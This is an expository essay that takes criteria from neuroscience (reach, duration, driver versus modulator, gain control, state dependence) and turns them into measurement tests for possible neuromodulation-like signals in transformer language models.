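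Dopamine may well signal both locally and diffusely. CU Anschutz's *New discovery reveals dopamine operates with surgical precision*, a university account of research led by Christopher Ford, describes local signaling. Ford's group has since found a role for diffuse signaling, the older view, as well. In *Distinct forms of dopamine transmission control locomotion and learning* (McGregor, Yee and colleagues, 2026), they eliminated the release that makes dopamine build up in the fluid between cells, while leaving brief, local activation of receptors intact. This made striatal circuits less excitable and reduced movement, but the local signals were enough to support learning.

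A signal can be delivered precisely and still have wide reach. If thousands of dopamine contacts all carry the same signal at the same time, that signal has wide reach even if no molecule travels more than a micrometre. Glutamate fails the criterion because each synapse carries its own signal, not because the gap is narrow. A language model has no fluid for a signal to diffuse through, so the criterion should require that many targets receive the same signal, without specifying how it gets to them.

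### Measuring reach in a model

The biology supports requiring only that a few sources affect many targets and that a few numbers describe what they send. The signal's level and effect can differ between targets. Noradrenaline, for example, has nine receptor subtypes, some of which help excite a cell while others help inhibit it. The signal also doesn't have to reach everywhere, since noradrenaline largely bypasses the striatum.

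To test a candidate in a transformer, a researcher can reduce it to a single number, such as the strength of one activation direction, and run the model twice on the same text with two values of that number. The values should lie within the range that occurs in normal use, since an extreme value would disturb almost anything. The text has to be the same in both runs. Otherwise one changed word would make the texts diverge, and everything after that word would differ for that reason alone. The researcher records the output of every attention head and feed-forward block at every position, then counts how many changed:

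$$\text{reach} = \frac{\text{component-position pairs that changed by more than a threshold}}{\text{all component-position pairs}}$$

Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, and it reads 100 tokens. It has 1,056 components at each position, which makes 105,600 component-position pairs. A signal that enters the residual stream after layer 16 at every position can affect only the upper 16 layers, or 50 percent of the pairs. If it enters after layer 16 at position 60 alone, it can affect the upper layers only at that position and the 40 after it, or 21,648 pairs, about a fifth of the total. A published result should include this maximum so that readers can distinguish a signal that few components respond to from one that enters late.

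The count of affected components needs a control because wide effects are common in transformers. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so almost any addition to it changes most later computation, even if only slightly. Replacing "soup" with "stew" near the start of a text would also have this effect. The researcher should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length as the candidate and use the results to set the threshold. If the random vectors change as many components by as much, the wide effect comes from the architecture and isn't evidence about the candidate in particular.

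A signal can also have a wide effect by directly changing only one component, such as an attention head whose output then changes everything downstream. To check for this, the researcher can let one component at a time respond to the signal while holding every other component's output at its value from the first run. In an equivalent test in a brain, noradrenaline would directly affect most regions, because the neurons that release it send axons to them. A single synapse at the start of a long chain would directly affect only the next neuron, however much the chain eventually affected.

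A signal's score should not drop when its targets respond differently to it. In a transformer, each component's weights determine how it responds to a given vector, much as receptors determine how a cell responds to serotonin. If a signal strengthens half the attention heads in a layer by 10 percent and weakens the other half by 10 percent, the average change is zero even though every head has changed. The test should therefore measure the size of each change and ignore its sign.

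When the model sets the signal's level itself, the researcher also has to check that the signal is low-dimensional. To do this, the researcher records the signal's strength at many layers and positions in many situations, then finds how few shared numbers can reproduce all the measurements. Bouchard and colleagues used two for dopamine. If each position needs its own number, the model has many similar local signals, and the candidate fails the reach requirement for the same reason glutamate does.

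### Short releases and long effects

Duration is harder to define, because neuromodulators are often released very briefly. Dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin neurons fire either in slow single pulses, called tonic firing, or in synchronized bursts, called phasic firing. According to Anumba and colleagues, the noradrenaline neurons of the locus coeruleus fire about one or two pulses a second when an animal is awake and calm, five to ten under stress, and in bursts at about 15 a second during focused attention. Serotonin neurons can be much slower, with tonic firing as infrequent as one pulse every 30 seconds.

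In the usual account, which Zhang and colleagues follow for dopamine, tonic firing maintains a low, steady background level and phasic firing adds brief peaks. Özçete and colleagues dispute the steady background, arguing that the often-quoted tonic level of about 2 nanomolar is an artefact of probes that average over a large volume and a long time. When a packet of dopamine opens, the concentration at the opening reaches hundreds of millimolar. Within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres, it has probably fallen by a factor of about a hundred million, to the nanomolar range.

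For example, if a neuromodulator's concentration at some point in the brain rises to 1,000 nanomolar for two milliseconds once a second, and is zero the rest of the time, a slow probe will show a constant 2 nanomolar, even though the concentration never stays at that level. This also affects theories about receptors. Neuroscientists used to think that D2 dopamine receptors, which bind dopamine tightly in the test tube, responded to the background level, and that D1 receptors needed a burst. But recordings indicate that D2 receptors need about 100 micromolar, delivered quickly, and then respond within tens of milliseconds.

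Özçete and colleagues favour the "domain-overlap" model, in which separate releases during tonic firing activate only nearby receptors. When many dopamine cells fire bursts together, the clouds of dopamine overlap and activate receptors in between. The pattern of firing would therefore change the signal's reach as well as its timing, which is another reason to test a candidate mechanism in a language model at more than one strength.

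A steady background of dopamine may still exist in some places. The simulations in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* produced isolated patches of dopamine in the upper striatum but a pervasive level in the lower striatum. The two regions had nearly the same density of release sites and differed mainly in how fast they removed dopamine, with the lower region removing it at a third of the upper region's rate.

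Özçete and colleagues also reject long delays and low specificity as defining features of volume transmission, though others have used them. They require only that the transmitter come from vesicles and that its action not be restricted to a synaptic contact. Delay and specificity don't separate the two kinds of transmission, because synaptic transmission can be slow and unspecific and volume transmission can lack both features. In the striatum, for example, acetylcholine neurons form few if any synapses with dopamine axons, but their firing can make those axons release dopamine about 10 milliseconds later.

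Their argument rules out delay as a criterion, but not duration. Delay is the time before an effect begins, and duration is how long it lasts. Acetylcholine reaches dopamine axons by diffusion and acts on them quickly. But it works through ion channels, and this effect would score poorly on duration. Volume transmission describes how a chemical reaches its target, and a chemical that travels this way may or may not modulate that target.

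The effects of neuromodulation can outlast a single release because the G-protein chemistry inside the receiving cell is slow, or because the release is repeated. Breton-Provencher and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers kept animals' arousal raised for more than an hour by stimulating the locus coeruleus in bursts that were each far shorter. A test of duration therefore has to distinguish an effect that persists after one release from an effect sustained by repeated releases.

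### The clocks of a language model

Seconds are a poor unit for a language model. Faster hardware would shorten every duration without changing the mechanism at all. A user who returns to a chat after a week can continue it as though no time had passed. Noradrenaline, by contrast, keeps breaking down while an animal does nothing. An application can include a real-time clock, as Bering's memory system did, but the network itself has none. The natural units are the computations it performs:

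- A layer, which makes one set of additions to the residual stream.
- A token, which takes one pass through all the layers.
- A turn, which is one complete reply.
- A conversation, which is everything in one continuing exchange.
- A training run, in which the weights change.

A signal's duration can then be a ratio:

$$D = \frac{\text{how long the signal's effect continues after its cause ends}}{\text{how long the affected computation takes}}$$

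A ratio above one means the signal outlasts the computation. Fast glutamate transmission has a ratio of about one because its direct effect ends at about the same time as the exchange it belongs to. A ratio only slightly above one is therefore weak evidence of neuromodulation.

It is hard to decide when the cause ends. Suppose a coding assistant reads an error message, and some direction in its residual stream becomes more active. The message remains in the context, so later positions can still attend to it. The direction may stay active for hundreds of tokens only because the model recomputes it from the message at each position, which resembles repeated firing more than a lasting trace.

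To separate the trace an error message leaves from the renewal that comes from attending to it again, a researcher can run the model three times, with the same text following the message each time. The first run includes the error message, and the second replaces it with a harmless message of the same length. The third includes the error message, but after a few more tokens the researcher prevents later positions from attending to it. Any effect that continues must come from the keys and values of the tokens in between, where the model stored some consequence of the error. The time this effect takes to fall to half its starting size measures the trace. The time the effect lasts when the message remains available measures the trace and the renewal together. Only the trace outlasts its cause, but renewal shouldn't disqualify a signal, because both occur in brains.

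Suppose the trace lasts 40 tokens and the full effect lasts 600. The model has 32 layers. A typical reply is 200 tokens long, the conversation runs to 4,000, and the training run covered 10 trillion.

| Clock | Length of one computation | Ratio for the trace | Ratio with renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 1/32 of a token | 1,280 | 19,200 |
| Token | 1 token | 40 | 600 |
| Turn | 200 tokens | 0.2 | 3 |
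| Conversation | 4,000 tokens | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Training run | 10 trillion tokens | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The same signal easily lasts long enough when its duration is measured in tokens, but not when it is measured in conversations. When it is measured in turns, the result depends on whether a renewed signal counts as lasting. Duration is ambiguous in brains too. An effect of noradrenaline that lasts ten seconds is 10,000 times as long as a one-millisecond synaptic exchange, but only a sixtieth as long as a ten-minute search for food.

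The tester should choose the clock to fit the claim before taking any measurements. Testing whether a signal modulates the choice of each word requires the token clock. Testing whether it makes the model more cautious for the rest of a reply requires the turn clock, and a claim about anything like a mood requires a signal that outlasts several turns. The layer clock is too lenient to use alone, because ordinary content in the residual stream would pass. For example, a vector can persist from layer 10 to layer 30 and have no effect on the next token.

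For mechanisms that act during training, duration can be measured in training updates. A learning-rate multiplier that stays high for 500 updates after a surprising batch of text lasts far longer than any single update. But the multiplier is part of the training process, so its long duration is not evidence of a lasting signal during a conversation unless some trace of it remains active when people use the finished model.

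## What separates modulating a computation from driving it?

A signal, such as the remembered location, can affect most of a system for a long time and still be ordinary content. The third criterion, modulation, should exclude such signals, but testers need a way to apply it without relying on a hunch about what counts as content. They can use a distinction from neuroscience. In 1998, S. Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery divided a neuron's inputs into drivers and modulators. Drivers transmit receptive field properties, meaning the stimulus features that a neuron responds to, such as position in the visual field. Modulators alter the probability of certain aspects of that transmission.

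### A small input that determines the response

The standard example is the lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus whose relay cells pass signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Sherman (2010), in *The Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, estimates that each relay cell in a cat receives about 5,000 synapses. Only about 5 percent come from the retina, while the cortex, the brainstem and nearby inhibitory neurons each supply around 30 percent. Bickford (2016), in *Thalamic Circuit Diversity*, puts the retinal share at 5 to 10 percent. Someone who only counted synapses might wrongly conclude that the nucleus relays messages from the brainstem and that the retina hardly matters.

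Yet a relay cell's receptive field is nearly identical to those of the few retinal cells that connect to it. If those cells respond to a spot of light in one place, so does the relay cell. When researchers stimulate the brainstem input, the relay cell responds more strongly to the retina, but it still responds to mostly the same spots.

Sherman and Bickford describe several physical differences that usually go with this difference in function:

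| Property | Drivers | Modulators |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | Large and powerful | Small and weak |
| Transmitter release | Reliable | Less reliable |
| Second of two quick pulses | Smaller response than the first | Usually a larger response than the first |
| Receptors | Ion channels only | Ion channels and slower G-protein receptors |
| Axons per receiving cell | Few | Many |

The slower receptors change a cell's voltage for hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. In a relay cell, that is long enough to control a calcium current that determines whether the cell fires in bursts or steadily. Acetylcholine from the brainstem excites relay cells through some receptors and inhibits the surrounding inhibitory neurons through another. Both effects make the relay cells more responsive and less likely to burst as an animal wakes.

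"Modulator" in this sense is broader than "neuromodulator". Sherman's modulators include the input from the visual cortex, which uses glutamate. A signal that modulates may therefore still lack the reach or duration to count as neuromodulation.

### Inputs that fit neither class

Bickford's review describes inputs that do not fit the division into drivers and modulators. Some parts of the thalamus receive their largest synapses from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze. These medium-sized synapses sit close to the cell body and act through ion channels, as drivers do, but many of them can converge on one cell, as modulators do. When researchers stimulated them at up to 20 pulses a second, the responses stayed the same size. At 100 pulses a second, the same axons could also release a peptide called substance P, which boosted the responses. Perhaps no single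 input determines what a cell in these regions responds to. Cells in one such region of the cat thalamus have much larger receptive fields than the collicular cells, which suggests that the thalamic cells combine many inputs.

Some neurons have more than one driver. Bickford describes work by Groh and colleagues on cells in the mouse thalamus that receive large synapses from both the cortex and a brainstem nucleus that carries signals from the whiskers. When both inputs arrived together, the cell's response was larger than the sum of its responses to each alone. An input can therefore change the effect of another input without being a modulator.

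Anatomy doesn't reliably identify drivers either. According to *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia*, a study of the mouse motor thalamus, modulator synapses are all relatively small, but driver synapses range from small to large. Electrical recordings can tell the two apart when a microscope can't. The direction of a pathway is also unreliable. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* points to evidence that signals travelling up from the senses commonly modulate and signals travelling back down commonly drive, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Direction would be useless in a transformer anyway, because within one pass every connection runs from a lower layer to a higher one.

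It is unclear how far the distinction between modulating and driving extends. *Thalamic neuromodulation and its implications for executive networks* notes that the distinction is based largely on the sensory parts of the thalamus and that functional evidence from the other parts was scarce.

A more philosophical objection is that the definition is circular, since a modulator is whatever alters the response to a driver, and a driver is whatever the modulators act on. *Predictions not commands* calls the definition "somewhat circular, but logically coherent". The circularity matters little if researchers can remove each input separately. Phillips and Silverstein (2013), in *The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control*, write that driving inputs are necessary and sufficient for a neuron's output, whereas inputs that only control gain are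 neither. Experiments can check this, and *Predictions not commands* describes several in which researchers silenced feedback from higher visual areas, for example by cooling those areas. Neurons in the lower areas kept their spontaneous activity and remained selective for much the same stimuli, though the strength of their responses could change.

These objections count against the idea that every input is permanently either a driver or a modulator. We can still ask whether a particular effect drives or modulates under particular conditions, and this narrower question is the one to ask about a language model.

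### Measuring the difference in awake monkeys

Researchers worked out most of the physical criteria with microscopes and slices of tissue. In *Spectrotemporal signatures of driving- and modulatory circuits across cortical and subcortical networks*, O'Connell, Barczak and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between driving and modulation in six awake macaques. They recorded from 207 sites in eight structures of the cortex and thalamus while the monkeys heard bursts of noise 1.6 times a second, saw flashes 1.8 times a second, or moved their eyes in a dim room. At each site they measured how much the local neurons fired and how consistently the local electrical rhythms lined up with each event. These rhythms reflect rises and falls in excitability, so an event that shifts them can change when neurons are ready to fire without making them fire.

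The team classified a response as driving if the neurons fired, and as modulatory if the rhythms lined up without detectable firing. These are the percentages of sites with each response in three of the structures:

| Structure | Noise: driving | Noise: modulatory | Flashes: driving | Flashes: modulatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary auditory cortex | 82 | 18 | 0 | 95 |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | 0 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
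| Medial pulvinar | 62 | 38 | 14 | 86 |

The medial pulvinar is a part of the thalamus that responds to several senses. In recordings there, driving responses aligned rhythms over a broad range of frequencies, while modulatory responses to noise and flashes aligned them mainly near the rate of the stimulus. When researchers raised the flash rate to six per second in a subset of recordings, the modulatory alignment also moved to six per second.

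A rhythmic stimulus can create false peaks at multiples of its rate. The team found more peaks at those frequencies than chance predicts when the monkeys heard noise, but fewer when they saw flashes, so the flash results are the stronger evidence. A larger limitation is that the monkeys heard the noise and saw the flashes in separate sessions, so the experiment shows that a flash can shift the timing of excitability in the auditory cortex, but not that it alters the response to a sound.

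The retina is the textbook driver of the lateral geniculate nucleus, yet 5 of the 11 sites in the nucleus had only a modulatory response to the flashes, which were fairly dim. A driver too weak to cause detectable firing can evidently look like a modulator, which is another reason to test a candidate signal at several strengths. Each test should also pair the signal with an input it could modulate.

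### Gain and addition

The best-studied form of modulation is a change in gain, the factor by which a response grows with its input. Suppose a neuron's response to an input $x$ is normally $f(x)$. With a second signal present, its response becomes

$$r = g \cdot f(x) + b$$

The gain $g$ multiplies the normal response, and the signal adds $b$ regardless of the input. Without the signal, $g$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. The table compares a gain of 1.5 with an added amount of 10.

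| Input | Normal response | Gain of 1.5 | Added 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Weak | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | 30 | 45 | 40 |

A researcher who tested only the medium input would measure 30 in both cases and could not tell them apart. Testing several inputs reveals the difference. Under the gain change, the strong input still produces three times the response of the weak one, and no input still produces no response. Under the addition, the strong input produces only twice the response of the weak one, and the neuron responds even without input.

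A researcher can estimate $g$ and $b$ by plotting each response with the signal against the response to the same input without it, then fitting a straight line. The slope is the gain, $g$, and the intercept is the added amount, $b$. Mishra, Kheradpezhouh and Arabzadeh (2024) did this for M1, an acetylcholine receptor, in *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing*. They recorded from 23 neurons in 17 anaesthetized mice, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They vibrated the whiskers for 20 milliseconds at a time, at five amplitudes from 0 to 200 micrometres. They then repeated the series with a drug that strengthens the action of M1 receptors, and again with one that blocks them.

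The average slope was 2.05 with the first drug and 0.78 with the blocker. With a slope of 2.05 and an intercept of zero, a neuron's response would rise from 4 pulses a second to 8.2. With M1 activated, 91 percent of the neurons had a slope above 1. The intercepts did not change systematically in either condition, as expected from a change in gain. The neurons also responded sooner and varied less from trial to trial. In a separate experiment that imaged 944 neurons in six mice, activating M1 raised the share that responded to the whiskers from 25 to 31 percent, without a significant change in baseline activity.

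The result is less clear than the averages suggest. Each line was fitted to only five amplitudes, and the intercept could differ from zero in individual neurons even if it shows no systematic change. When Mishra and colleagues activated M1 with a different drug, baseline firing rose. The same receptor may therefore add to a neuron's activity as well as multiply its responses, depending on how it is activated.

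Mixtures of this kind are common. Reyes (2026), in *Computing the effects of excitatory-inhibitory balance on neuronal input-output properties*, simulated neurons that receive both excitation and inhibition. In the simplest version, an excitatory input arrives with probability $p_E$ and inhibition cancels it with probability $p_I$, so the probability that it gets through is

$$p_{\text{net}} = p_E(1 - p_I)$$

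If $p_I$ is fixed at 0.5, the inhibition halves every response, which is a pure change in gain. But in a more realistic simulation, where a neuron also needs a minimum input to fire steadily, constant inhibition lowered the slope and raised that minimum. When inhibition grew in step with the excitation, the slope fell but the minimum stayed the same. The form of the modulation therefore depended on both the amount of inhibition and how the input recruited it.

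Experiments on whole brains have found similar mixtures. *The Visual Callosal Connection* reviews work in which researchers cooled one side of the brain to cut off its input to the visual cortex on the other side. Multiplying by a constant described most of the resulting changes well, but some neurons had a marked additive shift, and the review describes a continuous transition between multiplicative and additive changes. A tester should therefore report both $g$ and $b$ with their uncertainties, not just a label.

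### When the response changes in kind

Gain describes how much a neuron responds, but some modulation changes the type of response. Guarino and colleagues call this "switching" and distinguish it from "scaling" in their library of neuron models. Noradrenaline scaled the cortical pyramidal cells in their sample, roughly doubling their firing rate from 13 to 26 pulses a second. Dopamine scaled two types of cell in the striatum in opposite directions, depending on their receptors. Relay cells in the thalamus switched from firing a burst and then slowing sharply in the control condition to firing regularly under noradrenaline, acetylcholine or the peptide orexin-B.

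In the mathematical model, the switch happens at an exact boundary, which depends on the slower current that opposes further firing. Let $a$ be how strongly the voltage feeds this current, $\tau_w$ the time the current takes to fade, and $C$ the cell's capacitance, which determines how much charge is needed to change its voltage. The neuron switches when

$$a\,\tau_w = C$$

As its input grows, a neuron below this boundary can begin firing at an arbitrarily low rate, while one above it starts abruptly at some minimum rate. For example, let $\tau_w$ be 50 milliseconds and $C$ 150 picofarads. If $a$ is 2 nanosiemens, the product $a\tau_w$ is 100 picofarads and the neuron is below the boundary. Raising $a$ to 2.5 gives 125, which is still below the boundary, so the neuron's behaviour changes only in degree. Raising it to 4 gives 200, which is above the boundary, so the neuron can no longer begin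 firing at an arbitrarily low rate.

The formula $r = g \cdot f(x) + b$ cannot describe this, because the signal has replaced $f$ with a different function. A signal in a language model might similarly make the model ask for clarification instead of answering directly. No single gain would fit that change, though the user's question would still determine the subject of each reply. A test for modulation should therefore check for a change in how the model turns inputs into outputs, whether or not that change is a constant multiple.

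### Three tests for a model

To state the tests generally, let $F(x, m)$ be some measurement of the model's output when it reads the text $x$ with the candidate signal at strength $m$. The signal's effect on that text is

$$E(x) = F(x, m) - F(x, 0)$$

Suppose the model reads product reviews and has to answer "positive" or "negative". The measurement could be the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", so a score above zero favours "positive". Here are invented scores for a signal that doubles the model's sensitivity to tone and for a signal that adds 2 to every score:

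| Review | Without a signal | Sensitivity doubled | Added 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Slightly positive | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Very positive | 3 | 6 | 5 |

In **the no-input test**, the researcher checks whether the signal has any effect without relevant input. A language model always receives some text, so the researcher must use text with nothing for the signal to act on, such as a review that states only the delivery date. The doubling signal leaves the neutral score at zero, but the adding signal makes the model favour "positive" even though nothing in the review supports it. *Multisensory-inspired modeling and neural correlates for two key binocular interactions* describes the equivalent in brains, where some neurons cannot make another neuron fire but can change its output once it is firing.

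The researcher should compare $E(x)$ on irrelevant text with $E(x)$ on relevant text, and check whether the signal alone produces any particular answer. Requiring $E(x)$ to be exactly zero on irrelevant text would be too strict, because acetylcholine excites relay cells directly and one of Mishra and colleagues' drugs raised baseline firing.

**The interaction test** checks whether the effect depends on the input. The doubling signal changes the four reviews' scores by −2, 0, 1 and 3, while the adding signal changes each by 2. Negative scores are especially informative because increasing the gain lowers them further, while adding towards "positive" raises them. The comparison is less direct in neurons because they cannot fire at a negative rate. As with reach, random vectors of the same length are a useful control, because almost any disturbance will affect some texts more than others.

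A mechanism can pass the interaction test without being a neuromodulator. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, the effect of one driver depended on the other. Two pieces of ordinary content in a prompt can interact in the same way. For example, the word "not" changes what the rest of a sentence contributes to an answer.

In **the content test**, a researcher checks whether the signal alone is enough to predict the content of the output. The researcher sets the signal's strength at random for each text, then tries to predict the model's answers from the strength without seeing the text. The strength is randomized because a model that sets the signal itself may raise it for certain topics. If a "caution" signal were usually high for medical questions, the researcher could guess the topic from it, even though it supplied no medical content.

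Phillips and Silverstein note that information theory can make the distinction between selectivity and modulation precise. One way to do so here uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the text, $M$ the randomly assigned signal and $Y$ the content of the output. A pure modulator would satisfy

$$I(Y; M) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; M \mid X) > 0$$

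The signal alone gives almost no information about the answer, but it gives some when combined with the text. The doubling signal meets both conditions if half the reviews are positive and half are negative. It makes "positive" more likely for good reviews and less likely for bad ones, and these changes cancel overall. If most of the reviews were good, the changes would not cancel, and the signal would appear to supply the answer "positive". The researcher therefore has to balance the texts as well as randomize the signal.

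The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as content. If a signal makes replies more hesitant, anyone who knows its strength can predict the hesitation. This doesn't count against calling the signal modulatory when the task is to answer a factual question, because the content is the answer and the hesitation is how it is given. It would count against it if the task were to write dialogue for a hesitant character, because the hesitation would then be part of the content.

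### An addition that looks like a gain change

The interaction test can give different results at different points in the same system. Suppose a component squares its input, so $f(u) = u^2$, and a signal adds 1 to that input. Without the signal, inputs of 1 and 2 produce outputs of 1 and 4. With the signal, the inputs become 2 and 3, and the outputs become 4 and 9. The signal changes both inputs by the same amount, but it raises the first output by 3 and the second by 5. If we fit a line as Mishra and colleagues did, with the outputs under the signal plotted against the outputs without it, the slope is about 1.67, even though the signal only added to the input.

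With an exponential function, the disguise is perfect:

$$e^{u+b} = e^b \cdot e^u$$

Adding $b$ to the input of an exponential function is the same as multiplying its output by $e^b$, with an intercept of zero. Adding 0.69, for example, roughly doubles every output.

This happens in real neurons. *Synaptic depression enables neuronal gain control* describes granule cells in slices of rat cerebellum, whose excitatory synapses weaken when they are active in quick succession. Inhibition alone shifted the cells' input-output curve by a fixed amount, but the weakening synapses turned that shift into a change in gain. Random voltage fluctuations can have a similar effect. *Real Time Multiplicative Memory Amplification Mediated by Whole-Cell Scaling of Synaptic Response* explains that, with enough background noise, a neuron's firing rate grows as a power of its average voltage, much like the squaring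 function above. Mishra and colleagues' slopes could have arisen this way too. They counted pulses and did not measure the voltage inside the cells, so M1 activation might have doubled the firing just by adding to the voltage.

There are many ways to make the same mistake with transformers. Adding a vector to the residual stream is additive at that point, but each later block contains nonlinear functions. A gated feed-forward block, for example, multiplies one set of numbers by another. If the added vector raises a gate from 1 to 2, values of 3 and 6 that pass through it become 6 and 12, which is a true gain change for those values. A component that outputs zero for any negative input can mislead in another way. If a driver adds 1 to an input of −3, the output is still zero, so the driver could pass the no-input test just because it was too weak, like the flashes in the geniculate nucleus.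 Nonlinearity can also hide a gain change, as when a mechanism lengthens a vector and normalization then rescales it.

A claim about gain therefore has to specify where the researcher measured it. The researcher should measure a feed-forward block's output if the claim is that a signal changes how the block responds, and the logits or probabilities if the claim is about the model's choice of words. Neither measurement is more correct in general, just as accurate measurements of a cell's voltage and its firing rate can give different values for $g$.

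The same change can be a constant addition in logits and a constant gain in odds. In the soup example, "hot" had a logit of 5 and "salty" a logit of 4. Adding 1 to the logit for "salty" multiplies its odds against "hot" by $e$, about 2.7, and would do so in any other context. Dividing every logit by a temperature is different, because it scales the differences between logits without favouring a word chosen in advance. The content test gives the same result on both scales, because converting a logit difference into odds doesn't add or remove information. On either scale, a person who knew only that the signal was on could predict that "salty" had become more likely.

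## Must the signal come from the system's own state, and must it change learning?

A signal could pass the tests for reach, duration and modulation even if a researcher switched it on by hand. In an animal, the body controls the signal. Hunger, arousal, surprise and reward change how much of a neuromodulator the brain releases, and the neuromodulator changes how the brain processes what comes next. The resulting behaviour then changes the hunger or surprise that started the process, forming what engineers call a closed loop.

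### The same tone on an empty stomach

Hunger is a convenient example because researchers can produce it overnight. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to respond to two tones, one for food and one for water. Before each recording, the mice spent a night without either food or water. The team then played both tones to 11 mice and measured the peak response of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in standard deviations:

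| Night before | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Without food | 7.58 | 4.62 |
| Without water | 4.41 | 8.40 |

The tones were the same on both days, so the difference came from the state of the mice. Their behaviour changed too, with hungry mice completing 68 percent of the food trials but only 29 percent of the water trials. A mouse that keeps earning food eventually stops being hungry, so its behaviour also changes its state.

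The team also produced hunger artificially, using a drug to activate AgRP neurons, which are in the hypothalamus and become active when an animal lacks food. In mice that had eaten freely, this raised the average dopamine neuron's response to the food tone from 2.40 to 6.05 but did not significantly change its response to the water tone. Most dopamine neurons responded to both tones, so a general rise in their excitability should have strengthened both responses. Mamaligas and colleagues therefore think hunger probably acts earlier, on the pathways that carry information about each tone.

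That experiment used a missed meal as a proxy for the internal state. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, directly measured an internal variable, blood osmolality, which is the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood and rises as an animal becomes dehydrated. When thirsty mice drank for five minutes, 22 percent of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to the licking itself. A later wave of activity in 39 percent of the neurons began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone and the water was reaching the blood. Injected water activated many of these neurons and injected concentrated salt solution inhibited many of them, tracking the changes in osmolality. Drugs that lowered blood volume or blood pressure had much smaller effects.

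### Input, history and set points

A signal can depend on the system's state in several senses. In the weakest sense, it depends on the current input. A component that activates whenever a message contains an insult is an example, because the same message always produces the same level of activation.

A signal can also depend on recent history, so that the same input has a different effect after different events. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600. The tone began to trigger dopamine release after 36 trials in the first group and after 3.6 in the second. After ten trials, the tone would therefore usually trigger dopamine release in the mice that waited 600 seconds but not in those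 that waited 60.

The strongest kind of dependence involves a regulated variable, which the system keeps near a particular value called a set point. Let $d$ be the variable's distance from its set point. Suppose the signal is proportional to that distance, $m = kd$, and the behaviour it promotes reduces the distance by $bm$ at each step. Then

$$d_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,d_t$$

If $bk$ is 0.5, a distance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. Flies appear to regulate their energy supply with a similar loop. According to *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor*, glucose-sensing neurons in the fly brain weaken the response to sweet tastes, so a well-fed fly finds sugar less attractive.

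A set point can also determine how rewarding something is. In the model of *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, deprivation raises the value of a reward and therefore the dopamine response to it. In a simple version, the animal's drive is $d^2$, where $d$ is its distance from the set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls. A drink that reduces $d$ from 8 to 6 is worth $64 - 36 = 28$, while the same drink is worth only 4 when it reduces $d$ from 2 to 0.

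In these examples, the set point is for the body's water or energy. The animal doesn't have to keep dopamine itself at a particular level. The fourth criterion therefore requires only dependence on recent history, not a set point. A resting level is also different from a set point. The channels of Bering's memory system return to a resting level by simple decay, without correcting anything.

### Drugs and settings

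Tsuda, Pate and colleagues write in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network* that nearly all psychiatric drugs target neuromodulation. Such a drug might block a receptor or slow the removal of a chemical. It can have the same effect on a circuit as a change in the animal's own neuromodulator, but the drug's level depends on the dose and on how fast the body breaks it down.

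Mamaligas and colleagues used a drug to activate hunger neurons in mice that had unlimited food. The mice completed 65 percent of the food trials after an injection of the drug, compared with 22 percent after salt water. The drugged mice behaved as though they were hungry, and eating could not remove the drug from their bodies. The drug acted on part of a neuromodulatory system, but the animal's need for food no longer determined how active that part was.

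Tsuda and colleagues built something similar in software. They trained recurrent neural networks, in which neurons feed back on one another, to respond to a stimulus one way normally and the opposite way when all the connection weights were multiplied by a single factor, which was 0.5 in the first experiment. The team calls this factor a neuromodulator, and it fits the criteria of reach and of changing how the network handles its input well. But the researchers set it, so by the fourth criterion it resembles a drug. Its dose-response curve also varied between networks. In 29 networks trained with a factor of 9, the factor needed for half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5.

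A setting that a language model's user chooses counts the same way as a drug dose, even if the user changes it in response to a dull answer. The case is different if the user chooses only a target. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees chooses the temperature, but the thermostat controls the heating. Similarly, a user might tell a coding assistant to keep its failure rate below 10 percent, and the assistant might adjust an internal signal to do so. That signal would depend on the assistant's own state, even though the user chose the target.

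### Changing only the past

Mamaligas and colleagues kept the tones fixed and changed what had happened the night before. A researcher can do the same with a language model by keeping the final request fixed as a probe and changing the history before it. Suppose two transcripts end with the same 100-token coding request, but the model's last three programs passed their tests in one transcript and failed in the other. The researcher measures the candidate signal only at the request's tokens. If the signal's level differs between the transcripts, it depends on more than the current input.

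The difference might still reflect the topic of failure rather than the model's own performance. A third transcript can test this by including the same three failures in a log of another programmer's work. If the signal is just as strong there, it tracks failure in the text generally.

Next, the researcher has to check for feedback by running the model twice from the transcript with the failures, once with the signal free to change and once with it held at its level from the successful transcript. In a closed loop, holding the signal should change what the model does, perhaps by making it run fewer tests. In the free run, the results of the extra tests should change the signal. If the signal rises after failures but holding it changes nothing, it only reflects the failures. To look for a set point, the researcher can push the variable thought to be regulated in both directions, for example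 with a run of very easy tasks and a run of very hard ones. A regulated variable returns towards the same value from either side, but stops doing so when the signal is held fixed.

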